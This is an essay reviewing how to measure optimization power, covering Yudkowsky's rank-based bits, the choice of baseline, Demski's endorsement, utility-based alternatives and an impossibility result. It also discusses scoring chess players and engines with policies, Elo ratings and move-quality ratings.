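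The most serious drawback of using program length is that it ignores running time. Given unlimited time, a short program could play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end, so perfect chess could never score more than the length of that program. One can limit how long the baseline programs may run, but then one must also choose the limit.

### Whether the score depends on the observer

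All these baselines are probabilities, which are often understood as describing someone's beliefs. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that the measure seems to depend on how much the observer knows. The more someone learns about an agent's inner workings, the less its success surprises them, so its outputs would count as less optimized. A programmer who wrote an optimization algorithm and knew what result it would reach would have to conclude that it was no longer optimizing. Baker compared this to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, and doubted that such a definition could lead to an atomic theory.

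Alex Altair, who has written a series of drafts on the theory of optimization, replied that the score is conditional on there being no optimizer, whatever the observer believes. Knowing that the robot is in the room makes the tidy floor unsurprising, but it doesn't change how unlikely a tidy floor would be without the robot. Altair also defines optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering. The bits measure how much of this has happened but don't define it, just as length measures how big an object is without defining what an object is.

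The tidying robot example supports Altair. Suppose the owner learns something that lowers their estimate of the chance of a tidy room without the robot from one in 2,048 to one in a million. The robot's score then rises from 11 bits to 19.9, so extra knowledge can increase the score as well as reduce it.

But someone who knew every detail of the evening would know for certain whether the room would have been tidy without the robot. The baseline probability would then be either 0 or 1, and the score infinite or zero. A score in between is possible only if some details of the no-robot evening are left uncertain. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* avoids infinite scores by assuming a starting distribution with "full support", which gives every region of states a nonzero probability. This assumption is convenient for proving theorems, but it doesn't determine what the probabilities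 should be.

A commenter in the thread suggested replacing imagined worlds with a controlled experiment, in which the experimenter sets up the messy room and records what happens with the robot, then sets it up again and records what happens without it. Repeating this enough times gives a frequency that observers with different beliefs can agree on. But the experimenter has to decide what to reset each time. The score will be high if the parent is always away, and may be 1 bit if the parent comes and goes as usual. The experimenter can write this decision down for others to check.

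Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency involves decisions of this kind. On the account they use, an agent has a boundary, originates its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that judging each of these requires a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame. For example, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers. This choice matters for optimization power because it determines what must be removed to get the do-nothing baseline. Their argument is purely philosophical so far, and they leave a formal proof and a principle for choosing frames to later work.

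Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject this view because it makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They propose looking inside the system instead, at whether its own activity changes how it transforms its inputs. A thermostat fails this test, while an adaptive neural system can pass it.

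The objection seems too strong if applied to optimization power. A score with a stated baseline is relative in the same sense as speed. A train passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, but it isn't a matter of opinion once someone names the frame. Choosing the baseline is harder, and the test that Kagan and colleagues propose doesn't help, since it offers a necessary condition for agency and doesn't measure what an agent achieves.

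It is also hard to do without a prior. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several measures of power, meaning an agent's ability to get what it might want. POWER averages the best value an agent could obtain over a prior on reward functions, and critics say that the theorems built on it get their results from this prior. A similar complaint applies to optimization power, although its prior is over outcomes rather than goals. Empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions can carry into future states, needs no such prior but has no connection to what anyone wants. A "dominance order" also needs no prior, but it leaves many pairs impossible to compare. Optimization power is supposed to respect preferences and to compare any two agents, so it would be surprising if it could avoid a prior.

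### Tacos in Berkeley and in a desert

Another commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* worried about how the measure treats difficulty. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, even if the person wants it equally in both places. The commenter saw that a suitable baseline could reflect this difference, because a taco is less likely to turn up in the desert, but thought that "figuring out the “default” distribution is the entire problem, basically".

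Only some baselines reflect how much harder it is to get a taco in the desert than in Berkeley. If the outcomes are "taco" and "no taco", counting them equally gives 1 bit in both places. A baseline of doing nothing isn't much better, because someone who stands still is very unlikely to receive a taco in either place. A baseline of random actions does separate the two cases. If an hour of random behaviour ends with a taco one time in a thousand in Berkeley and one time in a billion in the desert, the scores are about 10 and 30 bits.

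The commenter is right that this 20-bit difference comes entirely from the two probabilities, not from the formula. Anyone who could derive those probabilities from first principles would already have a theory of why tacos are hard to get in deserts. But an experimenter could in principle measure them without such a theory, by releasing random walkers in both places and counting how many get tacos. This would be practical in Berkeley but not in a desert, where it would take a billion trials.

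The figures also measure difficulty for a random walker, which may not be the difficulty we care about. Suppose a typical person who wants a taco gets one nine times in ten in Berkeley and one time in a hundred in the desert. With this person as the baseline, the scores are 0.15 and 6.6 bits, a difference of about 6.5 bits instead of 20. Each baseline measures how hard it is for whoever or whatever stands in for the agent to get a taco, so there is no single difficulty that a correct baseline would capture.

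### Removing the agent from the baseline

Demski raises a different problem in *Meaning and Agency*, using an example of Yudkowsky's. A friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport in a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive, though he can't predict any of the turns. One possible baseline for scoring the friend is a driver who turns at random at each intersection.

Demski finds this baseline artificial, because it isn't what Yudkowsky believes. Yudkowsky can't predict each turn, but he expects the car to reach the airport promptly whichever way it turns, because the friend is a capable driver who wants to get there. To construct the baseline, he has to forget that the friend is competent while keeping everything else he believes about roads and cars. Demski grants that it is often clear how to do this, but suspects that a general procedure would need an "agency detector",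 some way to identify which part of the world is the agent before deleting it. If so, we can use the measure to check a suspected agent after the fact, but not to find agents.

Altair defended the baseline in the comments with two examples. Someone who climbs a hill expecting forest and finds a grid of suburban houses knows at once that some optimization process was at work, without having to forget anything. Someone admiring a competent friend can imagine what a typical person would have done. For a more general baseline, Altair suggested averaging over every possible trajectory of the whole system, including the optimizer's own, which makes little difference to the average. This removes the need to locate the agent but requires a probability measure over trajectories. Altair accepted that requirement because he thinks optimization is only meaningful relative to some other expectation.

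Demski's alternative is "endorsement". Alice regards Bob as optimizing for a goal if she would copy his choice after learning it, supposing she were pursuing that goal herself. The comparison uses Alice's actual beliefs, which include Bob, so she doesn't have to imagine a world without him.

Optimization power is a number, but endorsement is only a yes or no. Demski hoped to recover an ordering by asking whose choice Alice would follow if she knew both. He had not checked that the ordering was consistent, and a commenter found a counterexample in which advisers help Alice guess a coin flip. Yara is wrong a quarter of the time and Zed one time in a hundred, so Alice follows Zed over Yara. Xan knows nothing about the coin but signals whenever Zed is wrong. Alice follows Yara over Xan, because Xan's signal is useless without Zed's answer. But when she hears from both Zed and Xan, she does the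 opposite of what Zed says whenever Xan signals. So Zed ranks above Yara and Yara above Xan, but Zed does not rank above Xan.

Another reader asked whether Alice could recognize an agent weaker than herself, since a strong chess player wouldn't copy a weak one's moves. Altair had a similar worry about children, who seem to him clearly agents although he does everything more competently than they do. Demski replied that children often surprise him enough in pursuit of their own goals to count as agents. When they don't, he would look for their agency from "smaller" perspectives, with less time, memory or data. This seems reasonable, but somebody has to choose how small a perspective to take, and a child may count as an agent from one perspective but not from another.

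## Rank against value: how much better the outcome is

Even with an agreed baseline, optimization power depends only on where an outcome ranks. Suppose one agent has three options, worth 0, 0.9 and 1, and takes the one worth 0.9. Another has options worth 0, 0.1 and 1 and takes the one worth 0.1. If the baseline is a random pick, each agent scores $\log_2(3/2)$, or 0.58 bits, because two of its three options are at least as good as the one it took. The scores are equal even though the first agent got 90% of the highest value available to it and the second got only 10%.

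Alex Mennen raised this case in a comment on *A universal score for optimizers* and thought the first agent was intuitively the more successful optimizer. The post's author disagreed, because in a game without chance only the order of the utilities matters, and replacing 0.9 with 0.1 would describe the same preferences. Mennen answered that an agent that knew every payoff exactly would have no reason to pass over the best option, so the case makes more sense if the agents have to estimate their payoffs. Small estimation errors could then explain the first agent's choice, but the second agent must have been badly mistaken.

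Mennen's answer is convincing for agents that estimate payoffs directly, but it doesn't always hold, because a small mistake can greatly reduce the payoff. For example, someone who gets one digit of a safe's combination wrong gets nothing.

### Why use only a ranking

The main reason to leave out magnitudes is that different agents' utilities have no common scale. Altair gives another reason in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. He thinks only agents need utility functions, because they have to choose between gambles and a ranking of outcomes alone can't settle those choices.

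Neither natural selection nor gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, involves weighing one gamble against another. In natural selection, mutations arise at random, and some of the organisms that carry them die. Gradient descent adjusts the network in whatever direction reduces its error.

The post leaves open whether such processes lack magnitudes. If a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one, those frequencies might serve as something like utilities. But the post acknowledges that this is somewhat circular, since one would infer the ball's goal from its usual behaviour and then score the same behaviour against that goal.

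Dovetail, a research group that works on the mathematics of agents, also defines an optimizing system by an ordering of states, though it uses "optimization power" to mean optimization per unit of time. *Order-theoretic optimization* defends this generality on the grounds that a definition with fewer parts is easier to understand and a theorem with fewer premises is more likely to apply to real systems.

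### Choices under risk

The argument for rankings is weakest when results are uncertain. In 2024 a critic of purely ordinal definitions compared two agents. One reaches the best state 50% of the time and the third-best 50%. The other reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best 1%. The critic pointed out that we can't determine which agent does better from a ranking of the states alone.

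Averaging the bits ranks the two agents, but it can rank them wrongly. If all states are equally likely under the baseline, the first agent comes out ahead by 0.22 bits, however many states there are. But suppose the top two states are worth 1 and 0.99 and all the others are worth nothing. The first agent then averages a value of 0.5, while the second averages 0.98.

A similar problem arises when the state changes over time. We can't average ranks along a path, because ranks have no meaningful distances between them. We can score an agent on its best, worst or median state, but each choice favours a different kind of agent. For example, an agent only has to reach a peak once to do well on its best state, but has to prevent any decline to do well on its worst. Altair thinks we should never add up over the path, because only the later state matters, and anything worth remembering about the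 earlier ones will have left traces in it.

The critic concluded that the ordinal concept may not be very useful if measuring optimization in an uncertain world always turns into maximizing some numerical reward. This seems right for comparing agents that take gambles. The objection applies less to Altair's own project, which covers only deterministic systems that follow a single path, because "moving up an ordering" has a clear meaning for them without any numbers.

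### Ten thousand bits for a trivial improvement

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a more practical objection in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). The bits measure how hard a solution is to find, but not how good it is. An AI's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and Armstrong thought such an AI was not one to fear.

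Commenters replied that when a far rarer solution is only slightly better, it is because the problem leaves little to gain, not because the measure is faulty. Suppose every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization power is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. Even a much more capable AI could gain no more than that, because the problem is easy to solve almost perfectly.

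Whether an improvement is small also depends on the utility function. One commenter compared an investor who maximizes dollars with one who maximizes the logarithm of dollars. Both rank sure outcomes identically, but going from \$1 million to \$2 million doubles the first investor's utility and raises the second's by only about 5%. Another commenter added that the two would rank gambles differently. The first investor would give up a sure \$1 million for a coin flip between \$3 million and \$10,000, and the second would not.

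The reply successfully defends the measure, but Armstrong was asking which AIs to fear, and we can't determine that from the score alone. We also need to know how value rises with rank on the particular problem. It rises slowly on some problems, as in his example, while on others nearly all the value is in the rarest outcomes.

Altair described the second kind of problem in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), when he still thought ignoring magnitudes was a loss. Two optimizers achieve outcomes of equal utility, and the chance of doing better is the same for both, but for one the better outcomes have much higher utility. That optimizer seems less impressive because it missed far more, yet both get the same score. Conversely, an optimizer seems more impressive if the bad outcomes it avoided were worse.

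### The share of baseline utility

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to keep the logarithm while counting utility instead of probability. It measures every outcome's utility from that of the worst outcome, $w$, and asks what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved:

$$\mathrm{OP}_{\text{share}}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{y \,\succeq\, x} p(y)\,\big(u(y)-u(w)\big)}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,\big(u(y)-u(w)\big)}$$

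Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves this score unchanged. The score in the post was meant to give more credit for getting the second best of three outcomes when it is almost as good as the best. But the formula gives 0 bits to both agents in Mennen's example, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum, so the second-worst outcome always has a share of 100%.

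With more outcomes, the formula gives a higher score to the agent that achieves the less valuable outcome. If four equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1, 9 and 10, taking the 9 scores 0.07 bits. If they are worth 0, 1, 2 and 10, taking the 2 scores 0.12 bits. In general, raising the value of the achieved outcome, with its rank and everything else fixed, increases its share, so it can never raise the score.

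The post instead rejects the measure because it depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome could never happen. If we add a disaster with zero probability and a utility of minus one million to Mennen's example, both agents' scores rise from 0 to about 0.58 bits. This is because every real outcome is now almost equally far above the worst one, so the shares nearly equal plain probabilities. Under the post's formula, an invented disaster therefore moves the score up toward the rank score, although the post claims it can make the score arbitrarily low. The objection still holds, since an impossible event shouldn't change the score.

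A commenter suggested measuring from the status quo instead, so that someone who turns \$1,000 into \$1 million gets more credit than someone who already had \$1 million and did nothing. But if we measure from the baseline's average utility, the gains and losses in the denominator cancel, and the formula divides by zero.

### Utility as description length

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects utility to bits in another way. He describes optimizing a system as making its state easier to compress under a particular model. To build the model from a utility function, one gives each outcome the probability

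$$q_u(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{u(y)}}$$

An efficient code describes outcome $x$ in $-\log_2 q_u(x)$ bits, which equals a constant minus $u(x)$. Each extra unit of utility therefore shortens the description by one bit, and an action that maximizes expected utility also minimizes expected description length.

The equivalence is exact, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that it doesn't give us a way to measure optimization power. One action's advantage over another in bits is its advantage in expected utility. Multiplying all the utilities by 10 leaves the preferences unchanged but also multiplies every advantage in bits by 10. One commenter suggested that real systems may have a natural scale, because they choose better options more often without always choosing the best. The scale would show how large a difference has to be before they respond to it. Someone asked where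 that scale comes from, but nobody in the thread had an answer.

A comment on Wentworth's post shows that the number of bits needed to describe the world need not reflect how much better the world has become. If a world takes 100 bits to describe, and an agent hates a randomly chosen quarter of the possible states and likes the rest, restricting the world to the liked states shortens the description only to 99.58 bits. This 0.42-bit reduction is also the rank score for reaching a liked state, and it is the same whether the hated states are slightly annoying or unbearable. Wentworth's code does reflect the difference, but only because he builds it from the utilities.

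### Measuring the gain directly

Other proposals start from the gain in expected utility and look for something to divide it by. Altair's 2012 post treats optimization as a continuous process. He wanted the score to have the same sign as the change in expected utility, and he wanted constant optimization power to produce exponential growth, since optimizers often use their gains to make further gains. If $E$ is expected utility and $E'$ is its rate of change, he arrived at

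$$\mathrm{OP} = \frac{E'}{|E|}$$

Rescaling utility doesn't affect this ratio, but adding a constant does. An agent whose expected utility is 10 and rising by 1 a day scores 0.1. If we add 90 to all its utilities, it scores 0.01 with the same preferences. Altair tried to justify a natural zero for utility by arguing that something with no resources can't act. A commenter replied that he was confusing the utility of the present state with the resources for improving future ones. Altair also found the formula's absolute value ad hoc, and the formula is undefined when expected utility is zero.

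In the same thread, Mennen proposed dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of the agent's options. When every option has a certain result, as in his example, this is the same as using the spread of utilities under the baseline:

$$\mathrm{OP} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_a}(u)-\mathbb{E}_p(u)}{\sigma_p(u)}$$

Here $p$ is the baseline, $p_a$ is the distribution over outcomes after the agent acts, and $\sigma_p(u)$ is the standard deviation of utility under the baseline. The score no longer changes when we add a constant to utility, rescale it, or include disasters with zero probability. The agent that takes 0.9 scores +0.59. The one that takes 0.1 scores −0.59, which is negative because its result is below the average of a random pick.

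Scores in standard deviations behave very differently from bits. If a goal is either achieved or not, and the baseline chance of achieving it is $q$, an agent that is certain to succeed scores $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ standard deviations. A one-in-a-million success, worth 19.9 bits, scores about 1,000 standard deviations, and a one-in-a-trillion success scores about a million.

A rare jackpot can also make a good result look negligible when it is measured in standard deviations. Suppose the baseline nearly always pays nothing, but has one chance in a million of paying \$10,000 and one chance in a million of paying \$1 billion. If an agent values money in proportion to its amount and gets the \$10,000, it scores 18.9 bits by rank but is only 0.009 standard deviations above the baseline mean.

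Commenters also suggested scores with a fixed best value. One is the share of the possible gain achieved, which is 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the baseline average, and works only if utility has an upper limit. In Mennen's example, the scores are 0.73 and −0.42. Another, from the comments on *What is optimization power, formally?*, is regret, the gap between an agent's payoff and the best one available. The regrets in the same example are 0.1 and 0.9, but like all differences in utility, they change when we rescale utility.

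### Six conditions and what they leave

The sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), asks what a satisfactory score would look like in general. It treats the score as a function of the baseline $p$, the distribution $p_a$ after the action, and the utility function $u$, with finitely many outcomes. It sets six formal conditions:

1. *Continuity*: the score is continuous in $p$, $p_a$ and $u$.
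2. *Invariance under positive scaling*: replacing $u$ with $\alpha u$, for any $\alpha > 0$, doesn't change the score.
3. *Invariance under translation*: replacing $u$ with $u + \beta$ doesn't change the score.
4. *Zero for unchanged expected utility*: if $\mathbb{E}_{p_a}(u) = \mathbb{E}_p(u)$, the score is 0.
5. *Strict monotonicity*: if $\mathbb{E}_{p_a}(u) > \mathbb{E}_{p_b}(u)$, action $a$ scores higher than action $b$.
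6. *Convex-linearity*: doing $a$ with probability $\lambda$ and $b$ otherwise scores $\lambda$ times the score of $a$ plus $1-\lambda$ times the score of $b$.

An informal seventh condition is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". It should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly, and it shouldn't depend on things like imaginary disasters.

The main result is that a score meets the first six conditions exactly when it has the form

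$$\mathrm{OP}(p,p_a,u) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_a}(u)-\mathbb{E}_p(u)}{s(p,u)}$$

where $s$ is a positive scale that varies continuously, ignores added constants, and grows in proportion when we rescale $u$. Convex-linearity means that the score is the average of some number attached to each outcome. By strict monotonicity, those numbers must rank gambles exactly as $u$ does. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that they are $u$ itself, apart from a change of zero and unit, and the fourth condition fixes the zero.

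We have to amend the conditions slightly to exclude completely indifferent agents. If we shrink all of an agent's utilities toward zero, scaling invariance keeps its score the same. But in the limit the agent doesn't care what happens, so the fourth condition makes its score 0, and continuity would then force every score to be 0.

The post's title calls this an impossibility, which is a little strong. The post shows that the six conditions allow only expected utility with a choice of unit, and it calls this "moderately strong evidence" that no such measure can be interesting. Mennen's score has exactly this form, with the standard deviation as the unit, so it meets all six conditions whenever the baseline includes outcomes of different value. Whether the score is interesting enough is a matter of judgement.

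Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the conditions. It isn't continuous, because the score drops suddenly when a slightly worse outcome improves enough to tie with the one achieved. It also doesn't give zero when expected utility is unchanged, since only an action certain to bring about the worst outcome scores 0. Most seriously, it isn't monotonic. With equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, a sure 3 scores 0.58 bits, while a coin flip between 0 and 4 scores 0.79, even though its expected value is only 2, below the baseline's 2.33.

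The post's own suggestion is to give up convex-linearity, following an idea of Scott Garrabrant's. One first chooses a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals, such as KL divergence. The score is then the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an equally good result:

$$\mathrm{OP}^{+}(p,p_a,u) = \min_{p'\,:\,\mathbb{E}_{p'}(u)\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{p_a}(u)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p')$$

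Disturbance beyond this minimum does not raise the score. If expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the least disturbance needed to get back to a result as good as the baseline. The agents in Mennen's example score +0.49 and −0.51 bits.

Oddly, Garrabrant's measure also gives infinitely many bits to an action certain to achieve the best outcome, even when there are only three outcomes, though the post doesn't mention this. The score is infinite because the divergence in this direction is infinite whenever an outcome that was possible under the baseline becomes impossible. Swapping $p$ and $p'$ would give 1.58 bits for the best of three, the same as the rank score.

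The table applies these measures to Mennen's example. It uses the advantage over the baseline average for Wentworth's bits and the before-and-after version in *Optimisation Measures* for Altair's ratio.

| Measure | Takes 0.9 | Takes 0.1 | Conditions it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank (Yudkowsky) | 0.58 bits | 0.58 bits | Continuity, zero for unchanged expected utility, monotonicity |
| Utility share | 0 bits | 0 bits | The same three, and "not weird" |
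| Description length (Wentworth) | +0.27 bits | −0.27 bits | Invariance under scaling |
| Ratio (Altair) | +0.42 | −0.73 | Invariance under translation |
| Standard deviations (Mennen) | +0.59 | −0.59 | None of the six |
| Least disturbance (Garrabrant) | +0.49 bits | −0.51 bits | Convex-linearity |

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* questioned the fourth and fifth conditions. Suppose someone who wants to maximize expected income can take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. The commenter saw no reason to assume that the robbery takes less optimization power. The reply was that this is reasonable if the measure is of how difficult an outcome is to achieve, but that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. A successful robbery that earns little and that the robber doesn't enjoy isn't a very impressive way of getting what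 they want, however hard it was. Yudkowsky's measure ranks outcomes by the agent's preferences, so if income is all that counts, the better-paid job scores at least as high as the robbery, even if the robbery is harder.

Invariance ensures that a score doesn't depend on how we write down one agent's utilities, but it doesn't make one agent's standard deviation of utility worth as much as another's, which limits comparisons between agents. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two identical agents, one with an easy task and one with a nearly impossible task, and asked whether they should count as equally good under the measure. He concluded that we should use utility-based scores to compare only agents with the same utility function. The post's author agreed that comparisons across utility functions can be unfair, but didn't think this ruled out an invariant measure.

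## Measuring humans and machines at chess

Chess looks easy to score. The rules define the legal moves, and a game can end only in a win, a draw or a loss, which nearly every player prefers in that order. The baseline can be how a reference player would have done against the same opponent.

Suppose the reference player is a club member who would win a quarter of games against a particular opponent, draw a quarter and lose half. A win then scores 2 bits, a draw 1 bit and a loss 0, whoever is playing. A grandmaster who beats the opponent gets 2 bits, and so does the strongest chess engine, or a beginner whose opponent blunders. A tougher opponent makes a win worth more, but every winner still gets the same score. If the club member would win only one game in a thousand, a win is worth about 10 bits for both the grandmaster and the engine.

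Averaging over many games helps only a little. If we ignore draws and use a baseline that wins each game with probability one quarter, a grandmaster who wins 95% of games averages 1.90 bits and an engine that wins 99.9% averages 2.00. Scoring a 100-game match as a single outcome separates them better, since 95 wins score 166 bits and 100 wins score 200. But these totals grow with the length of the match, as they do in the repeated number game.

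### Scoring whole policies

*A universal score for optimizers* suggests a different way to score chess players. It treats a complete policy as a single action, and the policy's chance of winning against a known mix of opponents as its utility. A player's score is the negative logarithm of the share of all policies that win at least as often as the player's own.

An invented game shows the difference between scoring policies and scoring single games. The opponent picks one of three openings at random. Each leads to a critical position with four possible moves, of which one wins and three lose. A policy names a move for each position, so there are 64 policies. Only one gets all three positions right, and a player who follows it scores 6 bits. Ten policies get at least two right, so a player whose policy gets exactly two right scores 2.68 bits. A random policy wins a quarter of its games, so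 scoring single games would give both players 2 bits for every win.

Real chess has far more policies. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) gives an estimate of $10^{40}$ legal positions. With about 30 moves available in each, there are roughly $30^{10^{40}}$ policies, so no player could score more than about $5 \times 10^{40}$ bits. Actual scores must be much lower, because a policy's choices matter only in positions that it might reach.

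A crude model gives a more useful sense of scale. Suppose the opponent always gives the same reply to the same moves, and the player has 30 moves to choose from on each of 40 turns and wins by choosing one of the three good ones every time. A random policy does this one time in $10^{40}$, so a winning policy scores 133 bits. Against a mix of opponents, the player would have to choose well in many more positions, so the score would be higher.

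### Estimating a policy's score

Sampling random policies from the baseline is enough to estimate a weak player's score, but it gives only a lower bound for a strong player. If a million random policies all do worse than the player's, we can be 95% confident that the share of policies that do at least as well is below about three in a million, which puts the score above 18 bits. If a billion all do worse, the bound rises to 28 bits. In the 40-turn model, finding the first policy that does as well would take about $10^{40}$ draws. At 200 million draws a second, the rate at which Deep Blue examined moves, that would take about $10^{24}$ years.

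The post suggests *rare-event sampling*, which draws good policies more often than chance would and then corrects for the bias. This requires a better player than the one we want to measure. In the 40-turn model, let a strong player choose each of the three good moves 30% of the time and a bad move the remaining 10%. This player gets through all 40 turns in about 1.5% of games. Each good move is nine times as likely as under random choice, so we weight each success by $1/9^{40}$. A few thousand games are enough to estimate the 1.5%, and multiplying it by $1/9^{40}$ gives the right answer, $10^{-40}$.

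The correction fails if the strong player has fixed habits. If it always plays its favourite of the three good moves, every sampled game is a win with a weight of $1/30^{40}$, and the estimated score is 196 bits instead of 133. The sample never includes the winning policies that use the other good moves, so winning looks rarer than it is.

The post accepts that the method needs a better player than the one being measured, and says this fits the intuition that "you need to be at least about as smart as the agent to measure" it. The method therefore can't reliably score the strongest engine of the day. For such cases, the post tentatively suggests giving the program extra search at each move and seeing how much it improves. A program that gains little may already be close to the best play. However, the post offers only an intuition that this might work, and no method for converting the improvement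 into bits.

The post doesn't calculate a score for AlphaZero at Go or for Deep Blue at chess. Even if it did, the difference between the scores would partly reflect the lengths of the games. Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, notes that a game of Go lasts over a hundred moves for each player. If one move in ten is good enough in both games, 100 turns of Go are worth 332 bits and 40 turns of chess are worth 133. AlphaZero would then score about 200 bits higher than Deep Blue, even though it was no more selective at each turn.

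### Elo ratings

Chess players measure ability with Elo ratings, which don't require anyone to count policies. The system turns the difference between two ratings into a predicted score, with a win worth 1 point and a draw half a point. A player whose rating is $d$ points above the opponent's has an expected score per game of

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points gives a predicted score of $1/(1+0.1)$, or 0.91, per game, and a lead of 800 gives $1/(1+0.01)$, or 0.99. After a series of games, the system compares a player's total score with the sum of the predictions and changes the rating by a multiple of the difference. If the multiple is 20, a player who was expected to score 6.2 points but scores 7 gains 16 rating points. As Regan explains, FIDE, the international chess federation, uses a multiple four times as large for young players and beginners as for players who have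 ever reached 2400.

Under the Elo formula, each 400-point difference in rating multiplies the odds by ten, and each difference of about 120 points doubles them. Doubling the odds resembles adding a bit of optimization power, and the two are related for single games because, if we ignore draws, Elo ratings give the baseline probability that a reference player would have won.

| How far the reference player is below the opponent | Reference player's chance of winning | Score for a win |
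|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 191 points | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| 400 points | 1/11 | 3.46 bits |
| 800 points | 1/101 | 6.66 bits |

Elo ratings measure how players compare with each other, not how few of the possible policies would play as well. Suppose one chess player outscores another by ten to one, and two people playing a simple card game have the same record. The Elo gap is 400 points in both cases, but one in ten random policies might play the card game as well as the winner, while almost none would match the stronger chess player.

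Elo ratings also have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating leaves every prediction the same, so the ratings of two separate groups are comparable only if enough members of one have played members of the other. Regan puts the number of notable games between humans and computers under standard tournament conditions in the low hundreds over 40 years, and says that games between computers don't connect to the human rating system. We couldn't tell from games between engines if all their ratings had drifted up by 100 points relative to the human scale.

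### Ratings from the quality of moves

A game has only one result but contains dozens of decisions, so we should learn more about the players by analysing their moves than by looking at the result. In the late 1970s, Ivan Bratko and Daniel Kopec tried this with a set of 24 test positions. People solved between 2 and 21 of them, and their scores corresponded clearly to their ratings. The test gave the program Belle a rating of 2150.

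Regan applies the same idea to complete games. His method uses the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate essentially every legal move in a position, and a statistical model trained on thousands of games by players rated from 1600 to 2700. The model accounts for people making larger errors when one side is already ahead. It estimates an "Intrinsic Performance Rating" from a player's moves, regardless of who won. Regan leaves out the first eight turns, repeated moves and positions where one side leads by more than 300 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The margins below cover two standard errors.

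| Year | Machine | Rating from moves | Opponent | Rating from moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2120 ± 490 | David Levy | 2280 ± 415 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2850 ± 190 | Garry Kasparov | 2585 ± 260 |
| 2005 | Hydra | 3160 ± 115 | Michael Adams | 2825 ± 175 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz, on a smartphone | 2905 ± 165 | Tournament opponents | 2250 ± 265 |

Deep Blue won the 1997 match by 3.5 points to 2.5. The figures suggest that it played better than Kasparov, but the two ranges overlap. Kasparov's figure is also far below his peak official rating of 2851, so either he played unusually badly or 205 moves are too few to judge him by.

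More fundamentally, Regan says that the method really measures similarity to Rybka 3, and that it probably loses resolution before a rating of 3100. An engine that found better moves than Rybka would score lower for playing them. The method rates the winners of three computer championships between 2011 and 2015 near 3000 and shows no progress, although engines were improving. Here too, the reference engine has to be stronger than the player. Endgames with up to seven pieces are an exception, because computers have worked out perfect play for every position. Guy Haworth therefore proposed using tables of these endgames to benchmark players.

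The effect of a mistake on a game's result also depends on who is playing. Regan used the engine Stockfish 7 to evaluate positions from human games, and compared its evaluations with the points that players went on to score. The curve relating evaluation to score was about 60% steeper for players rated in the 2600s than for players rated in the 1600s. An advantage such as a one-pawn lead helped the weaker players less because they more often gave it back.

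*Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022) combines the quality of a player's moves with the result of the game. For each move, an engine estimates the points the player could expect before and after it, and the difference is the move's expected loss. With a 50% chance of winning and a 30% chance of drawing, a player can expect 0.65 points. A move that cuts the chance of winning to 40%, with the chance of a draw unchanged, has an expected loss of 0.10. "Game Intelligence" is the player's actual points minus the sum of these losses. A player whose expected losses total 0.4 scores 0.6 for a win, 0.1 for a draw and −0.4 for a defeat.

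Ismail applied this to more than a million moves by leading grandmasters, using Stockfish to evaluate them. Bobby Fischer averaged −0.02, and Magnus Carlsen and Garry Kasparov each averaged −0.03. These averages are statistically indistinguishable. But Carlsen lost 0.66 points a game through errors, compared with 0.71 for Kasparov and 0.75 for Fischer, and these differences are significant. Ismail infers that Fischer's moves tended to provoke mistakes.

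Weaker opposition could produce the same pattern. With the losses added back, Fischer averaged 0.73 points a game and Carlsen 0.63. The formula doesn't adjust for opponents' strength, so a player can raise the score by entering easier tournaments. Ismail also warns that comparing Game Intelligence across different games may not be meaningful, even when they share the same three results, because each game demands a different level of skill.

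One could also calculate optimization power from an engine's ranking of the legal moves, but no score based on rank reflects how much better one move is than another. Ismail's measure reflects these differences because it uses expected points.

### Humans and engines today

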